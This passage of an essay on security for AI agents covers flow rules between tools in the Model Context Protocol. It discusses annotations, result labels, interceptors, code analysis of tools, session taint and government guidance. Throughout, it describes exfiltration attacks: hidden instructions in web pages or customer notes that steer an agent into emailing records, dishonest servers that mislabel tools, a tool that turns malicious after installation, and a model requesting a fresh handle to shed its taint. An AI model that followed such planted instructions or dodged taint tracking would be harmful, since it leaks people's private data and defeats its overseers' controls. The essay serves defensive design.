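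For the office agent, I would put the flow rules in the gateway and give the services simple checks that don't depend on the session. The mail server could accept the agent's messages only from the gateway, and the database could return only the fields the agent needs. These checks limit what can leak if the gateway fails or someone bypasses it, but only the gateway can distinguish an ordinary lunch invitation from one written after the agent read a customer's record.

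## The Model Context Protocol: what tools can declare about themselves

A gateway can keep customer records out of emails only if one label marks `read_customer` as a source of private data and another marks `send_email` as a route to outsiders. An administrator with fifty tools would rather get these labels from the servers than write them all herself. Servers already describe their tools to clients through MCP, but the protocol has almost no fields for such labels.

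As of December 2026, the current specification is the 28 July revision. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to a November blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### No field names another tool

*Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, lists seven fields in a tool's definition. The name, title, description and icons identify the tool. Two schemas define the form of its arguments and results, and `annotations` describes its behaviour. None of these fields can specify which other tools may supply its arguments or receive its results.

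The output schema of `read_customer` can specify that a record has a `phone` field, but not who may see the number. Results can carry annotations, but these cover only audience, priority and time of last change. The audience can only be the user, the model or both, so it can't replace a list of permitted readers like the one in FIDES.

It makes sense that servers don't write the flow rules, since whoever built the customer database doesn't know which email tool the office will install. The administrator who combines the tools has to write the rule, and a server can at most supply the labels that the rule depends on.

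The specification relies mainly on people to prevent leaks. It recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before each call and that a person always be able to refuse. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so there is little reason to depend on human review.

A newer feature lets a server mark an argument so that the client copies it into an HTTP header, where a gateway could read it to enforce flow rules without parsing the whole request. This would help enforce the rule of one repository per session, but it would not suit rules about who receives an email, because the specification advises against marking personal data this way.

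The other, described in a separate post on the Model Context Protocol blog, is a draft extension that lets a client send a file straight to storage without the model reading it. The client first asks the user, or follows the agent's policy if nobody is present. An administrator could put a source-and-sink rule at that point.

### Four hints and their defaults

The `annotations` field can hold four yes-or-no hints, which entered the specification in March 2025. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives their defaults and an example of how a client might use each one:

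| Hint | Meaning when true | If absent | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something | true | show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | false | retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside parties | true | check the output for untrusted text |

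By default, clients should assume the worst about a tool with no annotations, much as under default deny. Many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. According to the post, no client lets users filter tools by these hints or shows the hints in approval prompts. The closest feature in use is the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users turn on.

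Two of the hints matter for the office agent:

| Tool | Read-only | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | yes | yes |
| `read_customer` | yes | no |
| `make_chart` | yes | no |
| `post_internal` | no | no |
| `send_email` | no | yes |

`read_customer` and `make_chart` have identical hints, so a client can't tell from their hints that `read_customer` returns private data. The post suggests a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, but the client would need another way to learn which data is private. `openWorldHint` also covers both the risk of reading a stranger's text and the risk of sending data to a stranger. A version of the post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) development site describes a proposed `egressHint`, which would mark only tools that can send data out.

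Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for MCP's C# library, is closer to Hosmer's view and advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Most clients, however, trust whatever the user has installed.

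### SEP-1913: labels on results

People propose changes to MCP through numbered documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity to results as well as tools. A single label on a tool can't accurately describe every result if the tool returns different kinds of data, as GitHub's file reader does when it reads from both public and private repositories.

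Morrow's summary, which appears in the discussion of the Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists five labels for results. They record how sensitive the data is, whether it is private, whether it comes from the open world, whether it shows signs of malicious activity, and which sources it came from. The client combines them over the session. If *s* is the session's sensitivity, *p* its private mark and *A* its set of sources, each result *r* changes them as follows:

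*s* ← max(*s*, *s<sub>r</sub>*), *p* ← *p* or *p<sub>r</sub>*, *A* ← *A* ∪ *A<sub>r</sub>*

Sensitivity can therefore only rise, a mark stays once any result has set it, and the sources accumulate. This resembles the compositor's taint record but also includes the sources. A client could use the sources to tell an employee which data caused a refusal.

Here is how `read_customer` might return Rossi's payments. The field names are the proposal's, and the layout is a sketch:

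```
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text",
                "text": "Rossi: 48,200 euros overdue" }],
  "annotations": {
    "sensitiveHint": "high",
    "privateHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false,
    "attribution": ["customer-database"]
  }
}
```

An article on DEV Community gives an example of a rule that a client could then enforce: "do not send data marked private to tools marked open-world". Applied to the session's labels, it leads to these decisions:

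| Next call | Tool's `openWorldHint` | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `make_chart` | false | allow |
| `post_internal` | false | allow |
| `fetch_page` | true | refuse |
| `send_email` | true | refuse |

The rule covers the leak through a web address even though the administrator never listed that pair. It also stops the agent from emailing the chart, because the session stays private even if `make_chart` returns no labels. But it blocks the lunch email too, as would any rule that labels the whole session.

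She also wants to keep web text out of emails, which needs a second rule. The result of `fetch_page` would carry the open-world mark, and the client could refuse `send_email` in any session with that mark. She should name `send_email` in the rule, because "no outside data to open-world tools" would also stop the agent from fetching a second page.

SEP-1913 also allows a separate label for each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search results. `read_customer` could mark the payments as the company's own data and the notes as outside text. Per-item labels help most in a client that keeps results in variables, as FIDES does. If the whole record enters the context, the session gets both marks anyway.

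A result's label arrives only after the tool has run. SEP-1862, also by Morrow, would let a server supply annotations for a particular call before it runs. A client could then learn that the agent is about to read a private repository and block the call. This would avoid splitting the file reader into two tools, which Ntousakis suggested for SAMOS.

### Where the proposals stand

The March post lists five open proposals for annotations. The second column below shows their status in that post, and the third comes from the charter of the Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group, as it stood in July.

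| Proposal | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, trust and sensitivity | draft | draft |
| SEP-1984, comprehensive annotations | draft | draft |
| SEP-1561, `unsafeOutputHint` | proposal | not listed |
| SEP-1560, `secretHint` | proposal | not listed |
| SEP-1487, `trustedHint` | proposal | not listed |

The charter describes its list as incomplete, so a proposal missing from it hasn't necessarily been rejected. The list includes SEP-1862 as a draft. One of the group's open questions is whether the protocol should have annotations that change from one call to the next.

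None of SEP-1913's new labels are in the July specification. A proposal must normally be final two and a half months before a release to be included in it, so the deadline for the March 2027 release is mid-January.

The reference code is at an early stage. kapil8811's pull request *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which offered a Python library for SEP-1913 with tests and examples, was still open in April. The library would let servers declare categories such as health, financial and personal data, so the low, medium and high values of `sensitiveHint` may not be final. By June, the group's repository contained 37 kilobytes and had three stars, according to ecosyste.ms' *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026). Being one of the project's official repositories doesn't imply approval, because under the Model Context Protocol rules maintainers can open an experimental repository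 before anyone has submitted a proposal.

A company that runs both the client and the servers can add its own labels without waiting for the protocol to define them. Tool definitions have a `_meta` field for private keys, so the office could mark `read_customer` with something like `com.example/data-class: customer` and have its own gateway read the key. Ready-made clients will ignore it. The March post recommends this as a way to try out an annotation before proposing it. That seems sensible, since there is little evidence about how any of these labels work in use.

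### Interceptors: where the checks run

Labels have no effect unless a program checks them. The Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* describes many proxies and gateways that mostly can't be reused or combined, so each client has to integrate with each product separately. Slides from Bloomberg (2026) list Amazon's AgentCore, Claude Code's hooks and OpenAI's guardrails among the existing products. The charter's working group, three of whose four leaders come from Bloomberg, wants to replace these custom integrations with a standard component called an interceptor.

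A validator is an interceptor that inspects a message and passes or fails it. A mutator changes the message, for instance by removing a phone number. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) explains that the order depends on the direction of travel:

- When a program sends data, the mutators run first, then the validators, and then the message leaves.
- When it receives data, the validators run first, then the mutators, and then the program uses the message.

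The validators therefore always check the message as it crosses the boundary. If they ran before the mutators on outgoing messages, they would reject an email that a mutator was about to clean. Mutators run one after another in order of priority, while validators can run in parallel because they change nothing.

Two details of the revised proposal are relevant to default deny. An interceptor that fails must block the message unless someone has configured it otherwise, according to a summary of the changes on GitHub. Validators also have an audit mode, which records what they would have refused but lets it through. An administrator could run a list of allowed pairs in this mode for a month to find out how much work it would block.

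A validator for `tools/call`, the message that invokes a tool, would receive the tool's name and arguments. A flow rule also depends on what the agent has read, so the validator would have to keep its own record of earlier results. The sample validator in the Go package on pkg.go.dev simply rejects any call to a tool named "dangerous_tool". Still, interceptors could cover more than a gateway does, because the charter includes requests to the language model. A validator of those requests could inspect everything in the context, including a customer record that an employee has pasted into the chat.

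MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design decision record from a team that makes such a proxy, notes that the proposal's original document, SEP-1763, closed on 22 April and that a pull request replaced it. In July, WorkOS still described the original as open and listed a third type of interceptor, for observation, which the replacement had dropped. Both sources describe the proposal as unfinished, and WorkOS adds that it had no committed protocol version. The charter lists reference code in Go and C# as in progress, while the shared proxy was only an idea.

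### When a server labels itself safe

A dishonest server can make false declarations about its tools. Suppose the office gets `make_chart` from an outside supplier whose server marks it as closed-world but sends a copy of every chart to the supplier. After a customer lookup, the client checks the hint, allows the call, and hands over the data. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists the lack of any check on servers' claims as one of three basic vulnerabilities in MCP. The DEV Community article points out that SEP-1913 wouldn't change this, because the server would still write the labels.

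False labels are dangerous in only one direction, though. If a server exaggerates the secrecy of its data, the client refuses calls it could have allowed. That is a nuisance, and a hostile server could use it to stop an agent from working, but it leaks nothing. A client can therefore accept any label that makes it stricter. For sensitivity, it could use

*s<sub>r</sub>* = max(floor, declared),

where the administrator sets the floor for each server. An unknown server gets the highest floor, so its claims can't loosen anything, and a trusted one gets the lowest. Yes-or-no marks work the same way, with "or" in place of the maximum. For the outside supplier she would set the open-world mark herself, and the client would then refuse to send customer data to `make_chart`.

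Such overrides are the simplest reply to the objection, and setting them for five tools takes a few minutes. But they lose part of the benefit of having servers write the labels. The administrator may also be wrong, since unless she reads a tool's code, she can judge it only by its description. The March post recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever a company needs a guarantee, and running `make_chart` in a container without a network connection would ensure that it behaves as labeled.

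A second reply is to let someone vet the servers and admit only those on a list. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an MCP extension that does this, developed so that one company's agent could use Google's servers for mail, calendars and files. The extension addresses three gaps in MCP, which does not specify which servers a client may use, how sensitive the data involved may be, or which of a server's tools are permitted. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues that trustworthy annotations would make rules about combinations practical, because the enforcing program would no longer have to assume the worst about every tool. Stacklok sells software for governing MCP servers, but the reasoning holds for any company that vets them.

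A server can change after it has been vetted. A wrapper from the security firm Trail of Bits addresses this by recording a server's configuration on first use and requiring a person to approve any update. If the chart supplier later relabelled its tool, the administrator would be asked to approve the change. But if the supplier changed the code behind the tool and kept the old description, the administrator would not be asked to approve anything.

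### Checking a tool's code against its claims

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, derive the description from the code instead. Their prototype from Brown University, called Haven in the paper's file name, works in three steps:

1. An analysis program reads the tool's code and finds every effect it could have, such as writing a file or using the network. It turns these into a short description called a synopsis.
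2. The developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which can limit it separately for every call. The analysis confirms that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that nothing in the code alters the limits.
3. The client receives the synopsis when it connects. Before each call it compares the synopsis with a policy, then refuses the call or sends it with limits for the sandboxes.

The researchers' main example is a tool whose description mentions only that it writes text to a file. They added code that also reports the length of the text to an outside service. The synopsis exposes this in its last line:

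```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

A policy can depend on the session. For example, `context(sensitive-data) -> deny(net:write)` forbids network use once the session contains sensitive data. This tool-chaining rule applies to what the code can do rather than what the server claims. The supplier's chart tool would violate this rule if it ran after a customer lookup.

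Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four arrangements:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

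In the most relevant scenario, the agent uses one tool to copy a settings file into a project and later uses another to publish the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. The prototype can hide that file from the publishing command, so the agent can still publish the rest of the project. A rule that blocks all publishing after the agent has touched a secret would have blocked the whole project.

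Six replayed sessions show that the idea can work, but they don't show how often it would. The researchers chose the scenarios, planted the hidden reporting themselves, and assumed that a correct policy was available for every call. The analysis covers only tools written in Rust. Many servers use Python or JavaScript, where analysis is harder and would reject more harmless calls. The analysis also can't cover what happens inside the shell commands, databases or web services that a tool calls.

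This answers the objection about dishonest servers only if the client has proof that the server is running the same code that the program analysed. Adam and colleagues describe standard hardware methods for providing that proof, called remote attestation, but don't list them among the parts of the prototype. Without attestation, a supplier could submit clean code for analysis and run something else. The prototype as built therefore protects mainly against careless developers, who are a real but smaller problem.

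Code analysis also can't verify every kind of label. It can show that `make_chart` never uses the network, but analyzing the code of `read_customer` can't show that a customer's debt is confidential. Someone who knows the data has to decide that.

### Labels without a protocol session

A program enforcing a rule such as "no outside email after a customer record" must know which calls belong to the same conversation. MCP used to offer a session identifier that could help. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and the `Mcp-Session-Id` header among the July revision's major changes. The Agentic AI Foundation warns server teams that they can no longer rely on the protocol to maintain sessions.

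*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposes replacing sessions with handles, which are identifiers that a server hands out whenever it needs to connect several calls. For example, a shop's server returns a basket number, and the model includes that number each time it adds an item.

Connections are no substitute for sessions. A pre-release draft of the Model Context Protocol specification told servers to expect requests from several tasks or conversations and not to rely on earlier requests over the same connection. If a gateway tied taint to the connection, a customer lookup in one chat could block an email in another, and a reconnection could clear the taint, as in SAMOS. The labels need something else to attach to, and there are at least four candidates:

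| What carries the taint | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A handle that the model passes back | the model can request a new one |
| A conversation identifier added by the client | the protocol has no standard field for it |
| A separate access token for each conversation | the client must request and switch tokens |
| Labels that the client sends with every call | the gateway has to believe the client |

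Handles work better for tracking shopping baskets than security labels, because a model that has read a hidden instruction might ask for a new handle and appear to have no history. The client should therefore supply the conversation's identifier, outside the model's control. Every request already includes metadata about the protocol version and the client. A company could add its own metadata field to identify the conversation, but both the client and the gateway would have to support it.

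Under the July revision, the list of tools a server offers may depend on the caller's authorisation but not on earlier requests over the connection. A gateway that acts as an MCP server therefore can't remove `send_email` from the list just because the agent has read a record. It could remove the tool if the client then switched to a token with narrower rights. In either case, it can still refuse a call to `send_email`.

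SEP-1913 includes the fourth option. Its labels can travel with requests as well as results, so the client could attach "private" to every call it makes after a customer lookup, and the gateway would need no memory. This suits a stateless protocol. It would also help where two departments run separate gateways, since the gateway in front of `send_email` would receive the label that came from `read_customer`.

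All of these except the handle need a cooperative client. With a ready-made agent, the administrator may have to tie the taint to the employee's login. This is safe as long as the taint outlasts every conversation that contains a record, but one customer lookup in the morning could then block the agent's emails for the rest of the day.

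## The NSA's 2026 guidance and the missing standard

An administrator who has to improvise by tying taint to an employee's login might look to official guidance for a better method. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). When it released the sheet, the NSA (2026) warned that agents create risks that established defences do not adequately address, including those from tools called on the fly and context shared between tasks.

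The NSA includes the GitHub leak among its examples and blames it on the blanket access that users give GitHub's server. Narrower permissions would have prevented that leak, but an agent that needs access to one private and one public repository could still copy data from the private one into the public one. Three of the NSA's recommendations relate to such transfers.

### The recommendations applied to the office agent

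The NSA suggests that organisations align their tools with "data classification zones". Tools for public data, such as weather reports, form one group, and access to tools for health records or other sensitive data should be "explicitly controlled and segregated". The administrator could put `fetch_page` and `send_email` in a public zone and the other three tools in a sensitive one. She would then have to decide what a zone does, because the NSA doesn't specify what may cross from one to another. At least three readings are possible:

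| What the zones mean | Pairs allowed | `read_customer` into `send_email` | `fetch_page` into `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in different zones never exchange data | 8 of 20 | refuse | allow |
| Data may enter the sensitive zone but not leave it | 14 of 20 | refuse | allow |
| Each zone has its own logins, and data moves freely | 20 of 20 | allow | allow |

No reading meets both her wishes, because every reading allows web text to determine an email. The result also depends on which zone she puts `send_email` in, since the tool isn't tied to any particular data. If she puts it in the sensitive zone because staff write confidential emails, every reading allows customer records to leave.

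The NSA also tells developers to block or restrict parameter forwarding, in which one component reuses an input meant for another, when the data's source is "ambiguous or potentially user-supplied". This is the closest the NSA comes to default deny for flows, because data of unknown origin is not forwarded by default. But in an ordinary agent the model writes each argument from its whole context, so once a tool has returned anything, the source of every later argument is ambiguous, and following the advice literally would stop most work. It would also restrict an address that the employee typed herself, although CaMeL treats the user's own words as the most trustworthy source. And if a client has recorded that a phone number came from `read_customer`, the source is not ambiguous, so the recommendation gives no reason to keep the number out of an email.

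For chains of tools, the NSA recommends logging and inspecting each output before the next tool receives it. The inspection covers length, forbidden keywords, hidden instructions and "application specific policy enforcement". The first three items concern what an output contains, not where it is going. A customer record with no hidden instruction passes and can then go into an email. The administrator's own rules would belong under the last item, but the NSA gives no example of such a rule.

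The NSA writes that MCP-aware security proxies, which could run the inspection, "remain limited and are still maturing", and advises caution with them when the data is sensitive. The warning is reasonable, because few of the gateways on sale support rules about data flows between tools. For outgoing traffic, the NSA recommends an older and better-tested tool, a filtering web proxy with a list of permitted addresses. This would stop `fetch_page` from sending a phone number to an attacker's site, but it would also block every customer website that isn't on the list.

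The NSA's information sheet contains no format for writing a rule, no agreed set of labels, and no statement that a client should refuse a pair of tools that no rule mentions. Two administrators could follow it faithfully and end up with different rules. An information sheet doesn't have to supply these things, and the NSA calls for clearer protocol specifications and more work with standards organisations.

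### Default deny for tools is not default deny for flows

Other official guidance sets firmer defaults, but mostly for single tools. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit known for its checklists of security controls, published its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* on 20 April 2026. CIS's summary of the guide, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, lists "Deny-by-default for new capabilities" among the requirements, along with registries of approved servers and checks for changes in what a server offers. It also requires the server or gateway, never the model, to authorise each call.

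Suppose the office's supplier adds a tool called `translate`, which sends text to an outside translation service. Under the CIS requirement, the agent can't use it until the administrator approves it. She approves it so that staff can read foreign websites. Her approval opens ten new pairs, including `read_customer` into `translate`. The next time an employee asks for a customer's notes in English, the agent sends them to the translation service. Under default deny for flows, she would have opened only `fetch_page` into `translate`, and the other nine pairs would have stayed closed.

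The NSA (2026) had announced on 30 April that it was joining Australian and other agencies in publishing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre. Six agencies from five countries wrote it. They name the problem directly, warning that agents "may chain tools or actions together in unanticipated sequences". Their remedies, however, apply to tools, agents and single actions:

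- Organisations should restrict agents to "an approved allow list of tools and versions".
- They should refuse access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry.
- They should set hard constraints "such as deny lists".
- They should require human approval where errors are costly, and "network egress", meaning data leaving the network, is one of the examples.

The guidance thus denies tools by default but permits anything the agent does with an allowed tool unless the deny list forbids it. The approval step for outgoing data covers `send_email` and `fetch_page` as sinks, whatever the source, but it relies on people reading approval prompts carefully.

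One sentence in the guidance suggests that the agencies weren't focused on the distinction. They warn that incomplete allow lists may give agents more access than intended. An incomplete allow list should instead refuse too much, unless the system lets unlisted items through.

The agencies apply boundaries to one kind of flow, the handing of work from one agent to another, and suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". An office that followed this suggestion would have one agent read records and another send emails. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, which is stricter than any flow rule. By that standard, the office agent shouldn't have `read_customer` at all. The advice is safe, but it doesn't help companies that already give agents such access to do so carefully.

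| Guidance | A tool that nobody has approved | A flow that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | caution with newly discovered tools, no fixed default | block or restrict if the data's source is ambiguous |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | refuse | no default, but a person approves risky outgoing data |
| CIS summary | refuse | no provision |

The two American bodies also describe the protocol differently, apparently because CIS is describing what MCP makes possible and the NSA is describing what people have built. CIS calls explicit permissions a defining characteristic of MCP and writes that each capability "is granted individually". A month later the NSA reported that many implementations leave out authentication entirely.

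Industry groups have concentrated on naming the risks, which helps people discuss a leak but doesn't give a gateway a rule it can evaluate. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, has a top ten for agents. Its second entry, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, is the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a software vendor's account of that entry, includes chaining among the routes to misuse. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, approved its white paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) in January. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) presents the paper as a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

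Australia's public service has something closer to a technical requirement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for tools with typed interfaces, access controls and validation of inputs and outputs. A typed interface can ensure that an email's recipient is a well-formed address, but an attacker's address would also pass that check, so it can't replace a rule about where the address came from.

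### Standards work in late 2026

NIST, the US standards institute, has begun work on agents, but the official guidance from the spring doesn't use any results from that work. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend general NIST documents on zero-trust architecture, secure software development and AI risk management, none of which sets rules for data passing between an agent's tools. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that Microsoft's compositor uses, has a control for information flow, but it requires organisations to enforce a flow policy that they write themselves.

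AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, standardises the query that a gateway or other program sends to a separate policy service to check whether a request is allowed. Each query covers one request and specifies the subject, action, resource and context. A gateway could put "this session has read a customer record" into the context, but the companies running the gateway and the policy service would have to agree on the wording themselves. AuthZEN could therefore carry the information a flow rule needs, but it doesn't define the rule.

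In March, Brossard (2026, *Spec Proposal*) forwarded to the group's mailing list a comment by the maker of Intercept, an open-source MCP proxy. Intercept checks each call against the tool's name, the arguments and running counters, such as one used to cap spending. The maker asked how MCP could formally accommodate such checks. Counters record earlier calls, so Intercept already has part of what an order rule needs. But the counters in the comment track how much an agent has done, not what it has read.

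The most concrete text is *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical standards for much of the internet. The draft sets out how gateways between agents and tools should behave. Gaikwad surveyed twelve MCP gateways in early 2026 and found that no two were interchangeable without changes to the client's or server's configuration. He picked them for convenience, so they may not be typical.

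The draft dates from 13 August and is one person's submission, not the product of an IETF working group. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. Gaikwad requires gateways to expose only tools that the client has explicit authorisation to use, and recommends separate authorisation for each tool when a gateway combines several servers. This is again default deny for tools, but the draft has no requirement about passing one tool's output to another.

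Two of the draft's provisions would still help with flows. Under the July revision of MCP, a gateway must forward the private metadata attached to each request, though it may add to it. Gateways should also record themselves in a list of those a request has passed through, and each must append its entry without overwriting earlier ones. If a client attached "private" to a call as metadata, the label would survive any number of gateways that follow the draft, but every gateway would still need the same definition of "private".

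### What can go wrong without a standard

A company that changes its agent software can lose its rules. If the office moves from a client that enforces Invariant Labs' rules to agents behind Amazon's AgentCore, the rule "no outside email after a customer record" has no direct equivalent, because AgentCore checks each call separately. A hurried conversion keeps the permissions for `read_customer` and `send_email` but drops the condition that linked them, so the agent is then allowed to email customer records outside the company. Even a blank policy can change meaning in a move, because AgentCore refuses calls by default, while an empty allow list in Microsoft's governance toolkit permits them.

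Two vendors can also use the same word to mean different things. In the labels proposed for MCP, "private" describes only secrecy, while GitHub's server labels text from private repositories as both private and trusted. Someone connecting the two systems might reasonably write a converter that turns "private" into "private and trusted". The converter would then mark the notes field in Rossi's record as trusted, even though staff have pasted one of his own messages into it. If that message contains a hidden instruction to change the delivery address, the next agent may act on it.

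A label can disappear when one agent passes work to another. An employee asks the office agent to remind Rossi about his debt, and the office agent sends a mail agent in another department the request "Tell Rossi he owes 48,200 euros." The mail agent treats this as an ordinary request from its user. It has read no records in its session, so the session has no taint and the agent sends the email. In CaMeL's multi-agent extension, the variables keep their tags, but only because both agents run the same system. Gaikwad tried to apply his draft to A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and found a metadata field that could carry a label. The two departments would still have to agree on the label's name and meaning, and nobody has implemented the draft for A2A.

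Renaming a tool can stop a rule from matching it. A gateway that combines several servers often adds a prefix to avoid name clashes, so `send_email` becomes `mail__send_email`. A rule that forbids `send_email` after a customer lookup then no longer matches, and the emails go out. A rule that allows only `send_email` also stops matching, but the agent then can't send any email, so somebody notices the failure.

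The NSA also reports that many MCP clients can't specify a unique identifier for a tool, so an attacker's tool with the same name as a real one may run in its place. A rule that allows `make_chart` would then allow the attacker's tool.

A tool can change its behaviour while keeping its name. The NSA describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious server presented a harmless tool at installation and switched to malicious instructions after its second use. The agent was also connected to a WhatsApp server, and the altered instructions led the client to hand over the user's messages. The allow list of versions that the six agencies recommend catches an update only if the server declares one. CIS requires signed software and a baseline of each server's capabilities, which would catch the changed description. Neither would catch new code if the tool's description stayed the same.

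Buyers also have no test for whether a product enforces flow rules. In the IETF draft, gateways declare one of three tiers according to how many of seven functional layers they implement, and Tier 3 covers all seven, including policy. Gaikwad lists his own gateway, yamp, as Tier 3, "with the layer gaps noted", and discloses in the draft that its policy layer is only partly finished. A company that saw only "Tier 3" on a product page might assume that the policy checks were complete, and even complete checks wouldn't have to cover flows. A product's behaviour can also change between releases. Microsoft made its Agent Framework safer by changing the default label for unlabelled tools, but a company would need a test to notice a change that made a product less safe.

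### The case for waiting

None of this proves that a standard should come soon. OWASP's *Securing AI's New Frontier* (2025) repeats the Alan Turing Institute's argument that formal standards take time and involve a lot of process, while open communities can be "nimble". OWASP is such a community and has an interest in the argument, but MCP's recent history supports it. The CIS summary advises companies to treat the `Mcp-Session-Id` header as session state, not as identity, which was sound advice in April. In July, the new revision of MCP removed the header. A flow standard that attached taint to it would have been out of date about three months after the guide appeared.

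The designs also still differ in basic ways. SAMOS labels tools, FIDES labels data and the context, and CaMeL tracks single values. They block different amounts of harmless work, and no independent test has compared them all on the same tasks with the policies each needs. A committee that chose a standard now might settle on two levels of secrecy because they are easy to specify. Companies would then buy products that meet the standard but still let a web page control what an email says. Certifying such a product could do harm, because buyers who see the certificate may stop checking.

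Gaikwad's experience also shows that reading a specification can miss its defects. He implemented his draft in both Rust and Python and found two defects, one of which was in how tools were named. If an administrator called a server `mail__eu`, its email tool became `mail__eu__send_email`. The gateway split that name at the first double underscore and looked for a server called `mail`. If one existed, the request went to the wrong server. The draft now forbids such server names. It took working code to find this defect, and flow rules are harder to specify than names.

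Gaikwad argues for acting on the grounds that proxies for ordinary web traffic were once just as inconsistent, until a series of IETF standards defined their behaviour. But the comparison also supports some delay. The standards he cites date from 1999, 2014 and 2022, so engineers had years of experience with proxies before the first standard and revised the rules twice afterwards.

Waiting also has a drawback, because each product's private format gains users who will resist changing it. I would start with a shared set of test runs, which doesn't require anyone to choose a design. Some runs would contain a leak that every product must block, such as a customer record that leaves as a chart, in a web address, or through a second agent. Others would be harmless, like the lunch email to a supplier, and each vendor would publish how many of these its product lets through. The same runs could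 test both an order rule and an interpreter like CaMeL's, and the administrator could see how much work each would create for her.
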